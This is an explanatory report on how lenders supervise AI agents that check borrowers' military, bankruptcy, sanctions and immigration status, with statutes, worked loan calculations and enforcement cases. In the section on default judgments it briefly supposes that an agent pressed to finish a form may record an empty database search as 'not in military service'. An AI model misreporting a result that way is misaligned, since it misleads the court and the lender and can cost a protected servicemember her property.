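# Supervising AI agents that make legal eligibility determinations in consumer lending

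## What is an AI agent deciding when it checks a borrower's legal status?

A legal eligibility determination is a finding about whether a borrower has a status that changes what a lender may legally do, such as active military duty, bankruptcy or being on a government sanctions list. Lenders make these determinations throughout the life of a consumer loan. They have long used clerks, database look-ups and fixed software rules to do so, and have recently begun to hand parts of their work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a task over several steps, calling databases and other software and acting on the results.

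An army reservist who bought a car with a loan in 2024 has missed three payments, and the lender wants to repossess the car. US law ordinarily lets a lender do this after a default without going to court. But if the borrower has gone on active duty since buying the car, or has orders to report for it, the Servicemembers Civil Relief Act (SCRA) requires the lender to get a court order first. The SCRA chiefly protects people in military service on debts they took on before that service. A person or software therefore has to determine the borrower's status before the lender repossesses the car.

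A borrower's military status on a given date is a fact that an outsider can check afterwards, whereas a credit score estimates how likely the borrower is to repay, and a single default does not prove it wrong. The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement Between the United States of America and CarMax, Inc* requires CarMax, a large used-car retailer, to give the department a list of its repossessions since October 2023, with names, Social Security numbers and the dates of each loan and repossession. The department will run the list through the database of the Defense Manpower Data Center (DMDC), the US defence office that lenders query for military status, to find further violations. It announced the agreement on 23 February 2026, according to Orrick's *DOJ announces settlement with auto retailer* (2026).

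### The six steps of a determination

1. Notice that a question arises. An event can raise it, such as a planned repossession, or the borrower can, by mentioning a deployment on the phone.
2. Identify the person. The lender matches its customer, and any co-borrower, to one human being by name, date of birth and Social Security number.
3. Query a source. For military status this is the DMDC; for other statuses it may be a court's records or a sanctions list.
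4. Apply the rule to dates and facts. The lender compares the dates of service, of the loan and of the planned action with the legal test.
5. Act. The lender repossesses the car, goes to court, lowers the interest rate, refuses the loan or leaves the borrower alone.
6. Record. The lender keeps a determination record: stored evidence from which a reviewer can reconstruct what it checked, under which rule, with what result and by whom.

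The failures alleged against CarMax came from its policies and its handling of what borrowers told it, not from wrong database results. The Department of Justice alleges that between March 2018 and October 2023 the company repossessed the vehicles of at least 28 servicemembers without court orders. Company policy did not require a DMDC search once CarMax had charged an account off, meaning written it off as a loss, so it did not check those borrowers' status. The policy also allowed repossession from reservists who had orders to report at a future date, a mistake about the rule that even a perfect search would not have corrected. The department also alleges that CarMax took some vehicles after borrowers had told it they were serving. CarMax neither admits nor denies the allegations.

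In a similar but smaller case from July 2026, a "lease here, pay here" dealership in Mississippi, Alabama and Georgia agreed to pay over $137,000 to settle allegations that included repossessing a servicemember's leased vehicle after she had given the dealership a copy of her orders (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *When Military Orders Meet the Car Lot*, 2026).

Applying the rule can be hard because one fact can have different legal effects on different questions. A reservist who has received orders but has not yet reported is already protected against repossession. But that period does not count as military service when the lender checks whether the borrower was serving when they took out the loan. An agent that reads the orders correctly but stores only "in service: yes" has not recorded this difference.

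### When the question comes up

When someone applies for a loan, the lender may screen their name against sanctions lists. For many loans, it also checks whether the applicant is a covered borrower, someone the Military Lending Act (MLA) protects when the lender makes the loan. The answer affects pricing because the MLA limits the cost and terms of loans to covered borrowers. Later, the borrower may ask for relief, file for bankruptcy or stop paying. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explained that a creditor must identify a defendant's military status before it can obtain a default judgment, a court ruling against a defendant who has not responded. Foreclosure and repossession can each require a court order.

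Whether the lender or the borrower must raise the question of military status depends on the situation. Before a foreclosure or repossession, the lender has to check even if the borrower has said nothing. The SCRA's interest cap applies only after the servicemember gives notice, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Navigating the Servicemembers Civil Relief Act* (2025). A calendar date or an event in the loan system can trigger the lender's checks, but a borrower gives notice in words, sometimes during a call about something else.

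The result of a check can also go out of date. Under its settlement, CarMax must review what borrowers have told it and search the DMDC no more than two business days before it refers a vehicle for repossession, again within two business days after taking possession, and again no more than two business days before a sale. If a search after repossession shows that the borrower is protected, CarMax has one business day to try to reach that person by phone or in person and offer to return the car or obtain a voluntary surrender and a waiver of SCRA rights.

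### How an agent differs from older software

A fixed rules engine runs tests that a programmer wrote. A statistical model learns patterns from past cases and returns an estimate. TD's *Our Strategy* describes TD Auto Finance's credit adjudication platform as using machine learning, so the platform appears to be of this kind. An agent starts from a goal and works out the steps.

| Step | Fixed rules engine | Statistical model | AI agent |
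|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Starts on coded events, such as a repossession order | Can rank accounts by the chance that a status applies | Can also start from a sentence in a call, email or letter |
| Identify | Compares set fields by a set matching rule | Estimates whether two records belong to one person | Can compare documents and ask for more |
| Query | Sends the same query every time | Works on the data that staff or software supply | Chooses which source to query and whether to query again |
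| Apply the rule | Gives the same answer to the same inputs | Returns a probability, which is not a legal finding | Interprets the rule and the facts, and may vary between runs |
| Act | Triggers a coded result, such as a hold | Passes its estimate to a person or other software | Can write to the borrower, place a hold or order a repossession, if it has the permissions |
| Record | Inputs and rule version | Inputs, estimate and model version | Also every document, query and intermediate result |

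The agent is useful because it adds the ability to read free text, choose which check to run and act on the answer. Chad Koziel, an assistant vice president at the Canadian bank TD, told American Banker that fixed rules could not reliably work out borrowers' incomes from differing pay stubs, rental income and blurry phone photos (*TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*). For the arithmetic, TD's developers direct the language model to a calculator or a spreadsheet. A lender could divide a military check the same way, with the agent reading the orders and ordinary code comparing the dates.

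Reading documents also introduces new errors. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) tested a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste on 11 real corporate loan applications containing 13 exceptions to lending policy that the bank already knew about. The system marked 11 of them. It missed one because an application ended with a list of covenants, conditions that a borrower must keep to, from a previous loan, and the model could not determine whether they applied to the old loan or the new one. In the other case, the model recognised the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application had already declared it. The test was small and covered corporate lending policy rather than military status. But a borrower's file could easily hold orders for one tour that has ended and another that has not begun, and the same confusion would affect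 the agent's decision about whether the lender may take the car.

An agent's choice of which checks to run needs supervision because it may differ between similar accounts. A rules engine that skips charged-off accounts skips all of them, so an auditor can find the gap by reading the policy. An agent may run the search on one charged-off account and omit it on the next. Unless the record includes the checks the agent did not run, an auditor cannot tell an omitted check from a case where no question arose.

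Older systems can also act on their own, for example by freezing an account, but an agent can take more steps before a person looks. Cobalt Intelligence's *Auto Lenders Hand Underwriting and Collections to AI Agents*, a newsletter from a company that sells verification software, distinguishes the two by autonomy. An automated rule fires when a condition holds, while an agent plans and carries out several steps without a person approving each. The distinction is less clear in practice. Adam Maarec, a lawyer at Ballard Spahr, cautioned in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic AI in Consumer Financial Services* that much of what financial firms now do with language models is a more powerful form of the workflow automation they have used for decades. Asking which of the three additions a product has is therefore more useful to a supervisor than asking whether its seller calls it an agent.

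### Missed protections and false matches

A determination can be wrong in two ways. A missed protection occurs when the lender treats a protected borrower as unprotected, and a false match occurs when it assigns a borrower a status that belongs to someone else or to no one.

For the reservist with the car loan, the missed protection is the harmful error: the car goes, unlawfully, while its owner is on duty or about to report. A false match mostly costs the lender, which delays or files in court for an order it did not need. (At the application a false match can hurt the borrower too, if the lender offers nothing that complies with the MLA and turns the applicant away.)

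A sanctions check reverses this. The list restricts people rather than protecting borrowers, so missing a listed person harms the lender and the public, while a false match harms an innocent borrower. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, and learned that he could not because his name was on the government's "terrorist list", as the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) reported. His name was only similar to one on the list. The alert came from the credit bureau TransUnion, whose software compared only first and last names, not birth dates, according to Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021). The later lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and the trial established that TransUnion had passed the information on for 1,853 of them, Insurance Journal (2021) reported.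 No AI agent was involved, and the process failed at the second step, identifying the person.

A general instruction to "err on the side of caution" is therefore useless to an agent that runs both checks. Voboril's prototype tended to flag too much, which she considers better than missing violations. That is reasonable when a reviewer checks every flag, but in the sanctions check, loose flagging harmed Ramirez.

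A single accuracy figure also hides the difference. If one borrower in a hundred were on active duty, software that always answered "not protected" would be right 99 percent of the time and miss every servicemember.

### What lenders and vendors report

In May, TD (2026) announced an agent for mortgages and home equity lines of credit that classifies clients' documents, extracts key information, calculates income, tests figures against selected bank policies, performs consent checks, looks for discrepancies and writes a summary memo. The bank said the average time fell from 15 hours to under three minutes. American Banker reported that the agent has been in use since January 2026 and that a human credit adjudicator makes the decision. In the same article, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business broadly approved of the project but warned that people who check such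 work can get bored and stop checking carefully. TD's list of tasks includes no check for military service, bankruptcy or sanctions, so while the announcement is good evidence that agents now prepare lending files, it provides no evidence that they determine legal status.

People review less of the work in identity checking, a related task. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) report in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that their own identity-checking system for a consumer credit product completes about four in five cases without human review and refers the rest to human reviewers.

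Most of the other evidence comes from companies with something to sell. In sanctions screening, FinTech Global's *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%* (2026) relays a 99 percent reduction in false positives and agreement with human investigators in more than 98 percent of cases, with unclear cases going to people. SymphonyAI's agents cleared over 300 alerts an hour in that test, so even 2 percent disagreement would mean about six contested alerts an hour. The agreement rate does not show whether the agent or the investigator would have cleared those alerts, or which was right. The test was a proof of concept, and SymphonyAI's case study says only that the client intends to use the agents live. The consultancy KPMG, in *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance*, says agents eliminate 80 to 90 percent of false sanctions alerts, yet maintains that regulators will not accept AI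 as the final actor on a case. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if an agent dismisses an alert and nobody reviews it, the agent was the final actor on that alert.

Public evidence on military status is even thinner. The vendor Seiright describes an agent that handles SCRA intake and treats a spoken mention of active duty as notice to the servicer, the company that collects payments and manages the loan. This is the task at issue here, but the description is marketing and doesn't show how often the agent is right or whether a person confirms its findings. Another vendor page, *AI and Technology in Repossession Management*, claims that checks of state repossession rules now happen "instantly with zero errors". That claim deserves no weight without a test on known cases. No named lender appears to have disclosed an agent that decides military status without human approval.

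Even so, agents may be encountering questions of legal status on phone calls with borrowers. The vendor Salient sells agents for collections and disputes and lists the SCRA and MLA among the laws it designs for. Its customers include Westlake Financial, American Credit Acceptance, Exeter Finance and three publicly listed banks, according to Auto Remarketing's *Salient gains $60M in funding for servicing solution*. Salient (2025) claims that Westlake handles over 10 million calls a month with its product and has cut its servicing staff by 45 percent. These figures don't show who, if anyone, signs off when a caller mentions a deployment. In the CarMax case, the government alleges that some borrowers had told the company about their deployments and lost their vehicles anyway. A servicer that puts an agent on its collection line has therefore given it the first step of an SCRA determination,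 even if no one designed the agent for that.

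## How does military service change what a lender may do?

When a caller mentions a deployment, two federal laws may apply. The Servicemembers Civil Relief Act (SCRA) usually covers debts taken on before military service, and the Military Lending Act (MLA) usually covers those taken on during it. In The Consumer Finance Podcast's *MLA & SCRA 101* (2026), Jeremy Sairsingh, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, traced the SCRA's protections back to the Civil War, though the present Act dates from 2003. Congress passed the MLA in 2006 out of concern that high-cost lenders were targeting servicemembers.

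### Who counts as being in military service

For members of the six armed forces, section 3911 of the U.S. Code defines military service as active duty. Service runs from the day a person enters until release or death, including time away for leave or sickness. The definition sets no minimum length. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's handbook for national bank examiners, *Servicemembers Civil Relief Act* (2021, revised November 2025), counts annual training as active duty. A reservist therefore has SCRA protection during two weeks of annual training.

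National Guard members are harder to classify because they can serve under federal or state authority. Duty under section 502(f) of title 32, one of the laws that govern the Guard, counts only if the president or the defence secretary authorised it for more than 30 consecutive days. It must also be part of a federally funded response to a national emergency declared by the president. Sairsingh noted that a governor's order to the state Guard generally doesn't qualify, although state law may protect the member. Whoever reads a Guard member's orders therefore has to check the legal authority for the duty as well as the dates.

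Section 3917 of the U.S. Code protects reservists before their service begins, from the day they receive orders to report until they report or the military revokes the orders. This early protection includes the interest cap and the limits on repossession, foreclosure and default judgments. A copy of the orders may show only the issue date and the reporting date, not the day the reservist received them, which is when protection starts.

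### The 6 percent cap

Section 3937 of the U.S. Code limits interest to 6 percent a year on a debt that a servicemember took on before entering service, alone or jointly with a spouse. A debt in the spouse's name alone does not qualify. The cap is not limited to particular loan types, and the OCC tells its examiners to analyse products case by case.

To get the cap, the servicemember must give the creditor written notice and a copy of her orders, or another appropriate indicator of service, such as a certified letter from a commanding officer. She has until 180 days after leaving service to do this. The cap applies from the date she was called to service, even if she gives notice late in that period. It lasts until her service ends for most debts and a year longer for a mortgage.

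The lender must forgive the interest above 6 percent, so it can't defer the excess and collect it later. It must also lower each payment by the forgiven amount, and can't keep the payment the same and put the difference towards the principal. Changing the rate in the loan system isn't always enough, because section 3937 counts service charges, renewal charges and other fees as interest, except for genuine insurance.

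Official guidance differs slightly on interest the borrower has already overpaid. The Department of Justice's *Your Rights as a Servicemember* lists a refund among the creditor's duties, whereas the OCC handbook requires a bank to account for the excess and mentions that the bank may refund it. A lender that refunds the money satisfies both.

A creditor can ask a court to lift the cap on the ground that military service has not materially affected the borrower's ability to pay the higher rate. Only the court can make that finding, so an agent still has to apply the cap even if it finds that a reservist earns more on duty than she did as a civilian.

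A credit card can carry debts from both before and during service. According to the OCC, the cap applies to the balance outstanding before active duty. Later purchases are not pre-service debts. If the borrower opened the account as a civilian, the MLA would not limit the cost of those purchases either, because her MLA status is set on the day she opens the account. Based on the text of the two laws, the later purchases seem to fall under neither limit, and the servicer must track two balances on one account.

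### Repossession and foreclosure

Once a borrower has entered military service, section 3952 of the U.S. Code bars a lender from repossessing, without a court order, property she is buying or leasing. The bar applies only if she paid a deposit or at least one instalment before she entered service. It applies whether she broke the contract before or during her service.

The borrower doesn't have to tell the lender about their military service. In The Consumer Finance Podcast's *MLA and SCRA 103* (2026), Sairsingh described the rule as strict liability, meaning a lender that takes a protected borrower's car has broken the law even if it first checked the DMDC database and the database did not yet show a recent call-up. Only a person who knowingly takes the property in violation of the section faces the criminal penalty, which is a fine or up to a year in prison.

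Section 3952 contains no end date. Read literally, it would still require a court order after the borrower has left the military if she missed the payment while serving. Sairsingh, however, describes the requirement as applying during military service. The lender's lawyers should choose a reading and give it to the agent as a fixed rule. Otherwise, the agent may interpret the section differently for different borrowers.

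Section 3953 protects borrowers with mortgages during their military service and for one year afterwards. In that period, a foreclosure or sale is invalid unless a court has ordered it beforehand or the borrower has waived her protection. The section applies to a debt that began before her service, that she still owes, and that is secured by her property through a mortgage, trust deed or similar agreement. It covers personal property as well as land, so the word "mortgage" in a loan system may not identify every debt to which the section applies.

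Congress has twice extended the period of foreclosure protection after service, from 90 days to nine months in 2008 and to a year in 2012. An agent that relies on an old manual, or on old legal texts in its language model's training data, could clear a foreclosure months too soon. The lender can prevent this by storing the current period in ordinary code, with the date someone last checked it.

A waiver needs its own check. For repossession and foreclosure, it must be in writing, separate from the loan contract, and signed by the borrower during or after her service. A clause in the original car loan therefore doesn't count, even if the borrower signed it willingly and it mentions the SCRA by name. Sairsingh added that the statute requires type of at least 12 points. An agent can test the signature date and the form of the document, but whether the waiver covers the action the lender now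 wants to take is a question of interpretation.

### Default judgments

When a lender sues and the borrower does not appear, the lender must file an affidavit before the court can enter judgment. In this sworn statement, required by section 3931 of the U.S. Code, the lender must state whether the borrower is in military service and give the facts that support the answer, or state that it cannot determine this. The rule applies to any civil case, so it also protects servicemembers on debts they took on during their service.

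If the defendant appears to be serving in the military, the court must appoint a lawyer for her before it enters judgment. If her status remains unclear, the court may require the lender to post a bond to compensate her if she later proves to have been serving and the court sets the judgment aside. It is a crime to make or use an affidavit knowing it is false.

"Unable to determine" is thus a legal answer with its own consequences. Software that stores military status as yes or no can't record it, and an agent told to finish the form may turn an empty search result into "not in military service". A lender should require the agent to keep "unable to determine" available as an answer and to give the person who signs the search result itself rather than its own summary.

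Under the U.S. Code, the borrower can reopen the case if the court entered judgment during her service or within 60 days after it. She must apply no later than 90 days after leaving the military, and it must appear that her service materially affected her ability to defend herself and that she has a valid defence to at least part of the claim. But if the lender used the judgment to sell her property to a good-faith buyer, reopening the case doesn't take it away from the buyer. An incorrect affidavit can therefore cause a loss that can't be fully reversed later.

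### What the Military Lending Act covers

The MLA, section 987 of title 10, protects covered borrowers. The Defense Department's regulations define these in *Definitions*, on the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text, as members of the armed forces on active duty, and their dependents, when they become bound by the loan or open the account. Orders that specify a period of 30 days or fewer don't qualify, but open-ended orders do. A reservist on two weeks of annual training is therefore in military service under the SCRA but is not a covered borrower under the MLA. The MLA is broader than the SCRA for title 32 duty, which it covers without requiring a national emergency. It also covers members on full-time Active Guard and Reserve duty.

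Dependents are harder to identify than servicemembers. Taylor Gess explained that they include spouses, many children who are under 21, or under 23 and in full-time education, and parents or parents-in-law who live in the member's household and rely on the member for half of their support. Some lenders used to ask applicants whether they were in the military, but a soldier's dependent father-in-law could truthfully answer no and still be a covered borrower.

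The regulations exclude several large categories of credit:

- home purchase loans, refinancings, home equity loans and reverse mortgages;
- loans expressly intended to finance the purchase of a vehicle, with that vehicle as security;
- loans expressly intended to finance the purchase of other personal property, on the same condition;
- credit that is exempt from Regulation Z, the main federal rule on disclosing the cost of consumer loans.

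The MLA still covers credit cards, payday loans, private student loans and most unsecured instalment loans. Deciding whether a product is excluded can take judgment. Gess described the exclusion for vehicle loans as limited to those without a cash-out component, so a car loan that also gives the borrower cash needs a closer look. She also pointed to lawsuits in which courts have treated earned wage access, which lets workers draw on pay before payday, as credit under the MLA.

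For loans it covers, the Defense Department's rule in the Federal Register (2015) caps the military annual percentage rate (MAPR), the yearly cost of the loan including certain fees, at 36 percent. The lender must also state the MAPR and the payment terms in writing and orally. It may not force disputes into arbitration or charge a penalty for early repayment. The eCFR's *Limitations* also restricts certain rollovers and refinancings, and Gess mentioned a ban on requiring payment by allotment, a deduction from military pay.

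Most of Gess's clients give the oral disclosures through a toll-free number, with a script for the staff who answer it. If a lender puts an AI agent on that line, the agent's words become the legally required disclosure. The agent should read the approved text, because a paraphrase could omit a required element.

A loan that breaks these rules is void from the beginning, according to the eCFR. Gess explained that the borrower doesn't have to repay anything and the lender must return what she has already paid. The lender may also owe damages of at least $500 per violation, and knowing violations can bring criminal penalties. Under the regulation, a single prohibited term in the contract voids the loan. Even a loan at 18 percent would be void if the agent wrongly classified the borrower as a civilian and sent her the standard contract with mandatory arbitration. Gess advises lenders to write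 an exception for covered borrowers into the arbitration clause as partial protection against this mistake.

### One reservist under both laws

Suppose a reservist owes $18,000 on a car loan at 14 percent annual interest. She took out the loan and began repaying it in 2025. She receives orders on 1 March 2026 and reports for duty on 1 May. On 1 August she sends the lender written notice and a copy of the orders. Her duty ends on 30 April 2027.

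If the balance stays at $18,000, a month's interest is $210 at 14 percent ($18,000 × 0.14 ÷ 12) and $90 at 6 percent. The lender must forgive the $120 difference for each of the five months, a total of $600, and must continue to charge the lower rate.

The lender can easily get the start date wrong. Section 3917 gives a reservist the benefit of the cap from receipt of the orders, and section 3937 makes the limit effective from the date of the call to service, so the count should start in March. If the lender counts from May, when she reported for duty, it will forgive three months, or $360, and overcharge her by $240.

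The $600 is also a simplification, because the balance of a real loan falls as the borrower pays. If these were the first five months of a five-year loan, the lender would have to forgive about $586. The first month's payment would have to fall from about $419, the amount due at 14 percent, to about $299. An agent should supply only the dates and the rate and leave this calculation to the loan system.

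She could also have waited until after her service to give notice. The last day for notice is 27 October 2027, 180 days after her release. If she gave notice that day and her balance had stayed constant, the lender would still have to forgive 14 months of excess interest, or $1,680.

If she stops paying while on duty, the lender needs a court order or a valid waiver to repossess the car, whether or not she has sent any notice. Section 3952 gives her this protection because she paid at least one instalment before entering service. The MLA does not cover the car loan because she was a civilian when she took it out. Even if she had been on active duty then, the MLA would not cover it, because the loan financed the purchase of the car that secures it.

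In June 2026, while on duty, she applies for a one-year, $1,500 loan at 30 percent interest, with a $150 application fee. She would pay the principal, interest and fee together at the end. She is now a covered borrower, and the loan is not in an excluded category. The interest is $450, so the total cost with the fee is $600. Dividing that by $1,500 gives a MAPR of 40 percent, above the 36 percent limit.

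A lender that looked only at the 30 percent contract rate would approve the loan. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Terms of consumer credit extended to covered borrowers* (2015) counts application fees in the MAPR, with an exception for some short-term, small loans from banks and federal credit unions. The exception doesn't apply here, whoever the lender is, because the current definition of such a loan limits the term to nine months. At this rate and term, the fee could not exceed $90.

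The timing of payments also changes the rate. If the lender took the $150 out of the loan at the start, the borrower would receive $1,350 and repay $1,950, and the rate would rise to about 44 percent. Twelve equal monthly instalments with the fee due at the end would also produce about 44 percent, because she would have less of the money for most of the year. An agent that added the fee to the interest and divided by the principal would get the correct rate for only the original loan of these three.

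If the same loan is made on 15 April 2026, a different law governs it. By then she has her orders but has not reported, so she is not yet serving and the MLA doesn't apply. Under the SCRA's definitions, the loan is a debt from before her service. Once she sends notice and her orders, the SCRA's 6 percent cap would limit the year's interest and fees to about $90, compared with the $540 that the MLA would allow on a loan made in June. Both calculations depend on the agent having stored the date she received her orders separately from the date she reported.

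| Step | Car loan under the SCRA | June loan under the MLA | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out whether she is serving | Needed before repossession or default judgment | Needed at the time of the loan | Look-up |
| Find out when her orders reached her | 1 March 2026, which starts the cap | Not needed | Look-up if a record exists; otherwise someone must ask her |
| Place the debt before or during service | Before | During | Date arithmetic |
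| Check the length of the orders | No minimum for active duty | Must not specify 30 days or fewer | Date arithmetic |
| Classify the duty | Difficult for some Guard orders | Difficult for some Guard orders | Judgment |
| Classify the loan | Case by case | Exclusions can be unclear, as with cash-out | Judgment |
| Decide whether her notice is adequate | Written notice and orders, or another appropriate indicator | No notice required | Judgment if she sends something other than orders |
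| Find the last day for notice | 27 October 2027 | None | Date arithmetic |
| Work out the cost | $600 to forgive by 1 August 2026 | MAPR of 40 percent | Arithmetic in ordinary code |

### When a borrower mentions a deployment on the phone

Suppose the reservist sends no letter. In April 2026 she calls to change her payment date and mentions that she is "shipping out next month". Her remark does not start the cap under section 3937, because she has not provided written notice or any document. A servicer could conclude that its agent should change the payment date and end the call.

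That would be a mistake, mainly because the protection against repossession requires no notice, so she already has it. Her remark gives the servicer information it would otherwise have to find for itself. If the car is taken in May, strict liability applies whether or not anyone acted on the call. The recording also makes it harder for the servicer to deny that it knew, which matters under a criminal provision that requires knowledge. It would matter in the same way if a later affidavit stated that she is not in military service.

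Even for the cap, the servicer need not wait for paperwork. Section 3937 permits a creditor to use DMDC information in place of the borrower's notice and documents. The information must come from the creditor's "normal business reviews" of the database, and it is unclear whether a single search after a phone call qualifies. A servicer can remove most of the doubt by including such searches in its written procedures. It may also choose to give the lower rate before it has to.

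*SCRA Compliance with AI Agents*, by Pranay Shetty, chief executive of the vendor Sei, describes a system in which a mention of deployment, mobilisation or orders interrupts the call. The agent records the words and the time, opens a case and asks for the orders. It suspends adverse action on the account but does not apply the cap until the documents arrive. The design also includes a DMDC search after a spoken notice, and the agent may not treat an empty result as proof that the borrower is unprotected.

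Shetty supports the design by claiming that courts judge servicers by what they knew rather than by what the customer documented, but he names no case. Separating the hold from the cap doesn't depend on that claim, because the statute requires written notice for the cap but not for the bar on repossession.

The agent should start a check after even a slight hint of military service, but it should have no authority to decide from the remark alone whether the borrower is protected. Many checks will find no protection, because a software engineer may talk about deploying an update, or a father may mention his daughter's posting. Shetty concedes that the interruption slows the call. But a search and a short hold are a small burden on the servicer, while a borrower whose true remark is ignored can lose her car.

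News of military service can matter even when it comes from someone other than the servicemember. A husband who says that his wife has left for training may be a joint borrower, in which case the cap can apply to their shared debt. If he holds a power of attorney, the SCRA treats him as her legal representative, and he can send the notice for her. The agent should record what he says and his relationship to the account, and ask whether he has authority to act for her.

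If the reservist types the same sentence into a chat window and uploads a photograph of her orders, she has arguably given written notice and met every requirement of section 3937. The SCRA's rule on ending leases early requires particular methods of delivery, such as by hand or by post, but section 3937 specifies no method. A servicer should therefore treat the message and photograph as notice from the time they arrive, even if the agent was built only to answer payment questions.

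If the agent answers the borrower's phone remark with "Thank you, I've noted that you're being deployed", she may reasonably believe that she has claimed her rights and never send her orders. She could then miss the deadline for valid notice, which is 180 days after her service ends. The agent should tell her that the lower rate requires written notice and a copy of her orders or other proof of service, explain where to send them, and ask when her orders arrived.

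## How are bankruptcy, sanctions and immigration status checked?

A servicemember who mentions a deployment on a collection call usually still owes her monthly payment, and the lender may ask for it. Another borrower may say on such a call that he filed for bankruptcy that morning. If he did, asking him for a payment was already unlawful when the call began. If a person is a confirmed match on the US sanctions list, the law goes further and forbids almost any dealing with them.

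No general federal law stops a private lender from lending to someone because of their immigration status, although some government mortgage programmes have residency rules. For most loans, immigration status matters only as evidence about future income. An agent that applies the same yes-or-no eligibility check to bankruptcy, sanctions and immigration status can therefore refuse people the lender could legally serve.

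### Bankruptcy

Section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code creates the automatic stay, a ban on collection that takes effect when a borrower files a bankruptcy petition, without a judge's approval. For debts from before the filing, creditors may not start or continue a lawsuit, enforce a judgment, take property, enforce a lien or set off a bank deposit against the debt. They also may not try to collect in any other way, including by sending a text message asking for payment.

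The stay binds even a lender that has not heard of the filing. Most federal courts treat an act that violates the stay as void, so a lender that repossesses a car an hour after the petition may have to give it back. If the violation was wilful, an individual can also recover losses and legal fees, and sometimes punitive damages. Most courts call a violation wilful if the lender knew of the filing and meant to do the act, even if it believed the act was lawful.

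Lenders learn of a bankruptcy filing in several ways. The court mails a notice to the creditors the borrower listed, but it takes days and may go to a previous servicer. The borrower or his lawyer may call. The lender, or a data company working for it, can also search PACER, the federal courts' online records system. PACER's national index adds new cases overnight, so a search on the afternoon of the filing can miss the case. The court's own docket shows it sooner, so the agent should ask the borrower which court he filed in and what the case number is.

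The agent should stop collecting first and search afterwards. It has to stop more than its own messages:

- calls, letters and texts that other systems have already queued;
- scheduled debits from the borrower's bank account;
- repossession orders that outside companies hold;
- lawsuits, wage garnishments and foreclosure sales.

If the borrower filed under chapter 13, in which he repays some of his debts under a plan, section 1301 usually protects a co-signer on a consumer debt too. The lender may still file a claim with the bankruptcy court or ask it to lift the stay.

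A lender may have repossessed the car before the borrower filed for bankruptcy. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court held that merely keeping property seized before the filing does not violate section 362's ban on exercising control over it. That ruling does not cover selling the car after the filing, and the borrower can ask the court to order its return. The agent needs the times of the repossession and the filing, not just the dates, to tell which came first.

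A search can show that a bankruptcy case exists, but often not that the automatic stay has ended. The ban on collecting from the borrower normally ends when the court closes or dismisses the case, or grants or denies a discharge, whichever comes first. Property in the bankruptcy estate is protected until it leaves the estate. A court can lift the stay earlier for cause, such as when an uninsured car is losing value, but the order ordinarily does not take effect for 14 days.

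If the borrower had one bankruptcy case dismissed in the past year, the stay in the new case ends after 30 days unless the court extends it. Courts disagree about whether that applies to property of the estate, which usually includes the car. After two dismissals in a year, no stay begins unless the court orders one. An agent can collect these dates from the docket, but they do not always settle whether the lender may repossess. The agent should be able to impose a hold on its own, but a person should release it. In doubtful cases, the lender can ask the court for an order confirming that the stay has ended.

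The stay temporarily stops nearly all collection, whereas a discharge permanently ends the borrower's personal liability for particular debts. The discharge usually comes about four months after the petition in a chapter 7 case, which has no repayment plan, and after three to five years in chapter 13. Most student loans aren't discharged, and liens remain in place. Once the stay is over, a lender can therefore repossess a car after a default, but it can't ask the borrower to pay any shortfall on the discharged loan unless the borrower formally agreed to remain liable.

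A loan system that records only "bankruptcy: closed" doesn't show whether the borrower still owes the debt. He owes all of it if the court dismissed the case, but personally owes nothing if the court discharged the debt.

### Sanctions

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, publishes a list of people, companies and ships that Americans may not do business with. The law lets lenders choose how to check for matches. Civil liability is strict, as it is for repossession under the SCRA, but OFAC considers the quality of a firm's compliance programme when setting a penalty.

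Lenders normally screen applicants before making a loan and screen existing borrowers again when the sanctions list changes, which happens on no fixed schedule. The software compares names and aliases and returns every entry that scores above a threshold the lender chooses. These results are only possible matches. Nobody had checked the false alert that kept Sergio Ramirez from buying a car against his date of birth.

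OFAC publishes steps for assessing a possible match. The reviewer first checks that the entry is on the sanctions list and describes a person, not a ship or a company. If only a surname matches, the reviewer can dismiss the match. Otherwise, she compares the whole entry with what the lender knows about the applicant, including date and place of birth, nationality, addresses and passport numbers, and obtains any missing details. If several details still agree, she contacts OFAC.

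If the sanctions entry gives a birth year of 1961 and the applicant's passport shows 1994, ordinary code can find the contradiction, and the lender can rule out the match with little risk. But some entries have only an approximate birth year or none, and a missing detail doesn't show whether the applicant is the listed person. The agent can gather documents and compare the details, but a trained person should decide the cases where nothing contradicts the match.

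The lender should store each clearance as a finding about one customer and one list entry. If it marks the customer as "cleared" in general, the software may skip a new entry that does describe him.

If a sanctions match is confirmed, the lender can't make the loan. It must freeze any property of the listed person that it holds and report this to OFAC within ten business days. Even refunding a deposit, as a lender normally would for a rejected applicant, can be a violation, so the agent should lose the ability to move money on the account once the match is confirmed.

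### What changed for immigration status in 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans credit discrimination on grounds that include race, religion and national origin, but not immigration status. Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets creditors consider immigration status. The 2026 federal measures on immigration and credit build on that permission.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, and the Department of Justice began by withdrawing their October 2023 warning that policies based on immigration status could amount to discrimination by race or national origin. In the CFPB's *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026), published on 12 January, the agencies said the warning may have given the false impression that the Act limits lenders' use of immigration status. The withdrawal requires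 nothing of lenders and does not change borrowers' rights under the Act. The law firm Hudson Cook, in *Federal Agencies' Withdrawal of Joint Statement on Fair Lending*, told lenders they did not have to change anything, but it expected credit for noncitizens to shrink.

On 19 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14406, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026). It directs agencies, not lenders. The CFPB had only to consider clarifying that deportation and lost wages can affect a borrower's ability to repay, but the banking regulators had to issue guidance on the credit risk within 60 days.

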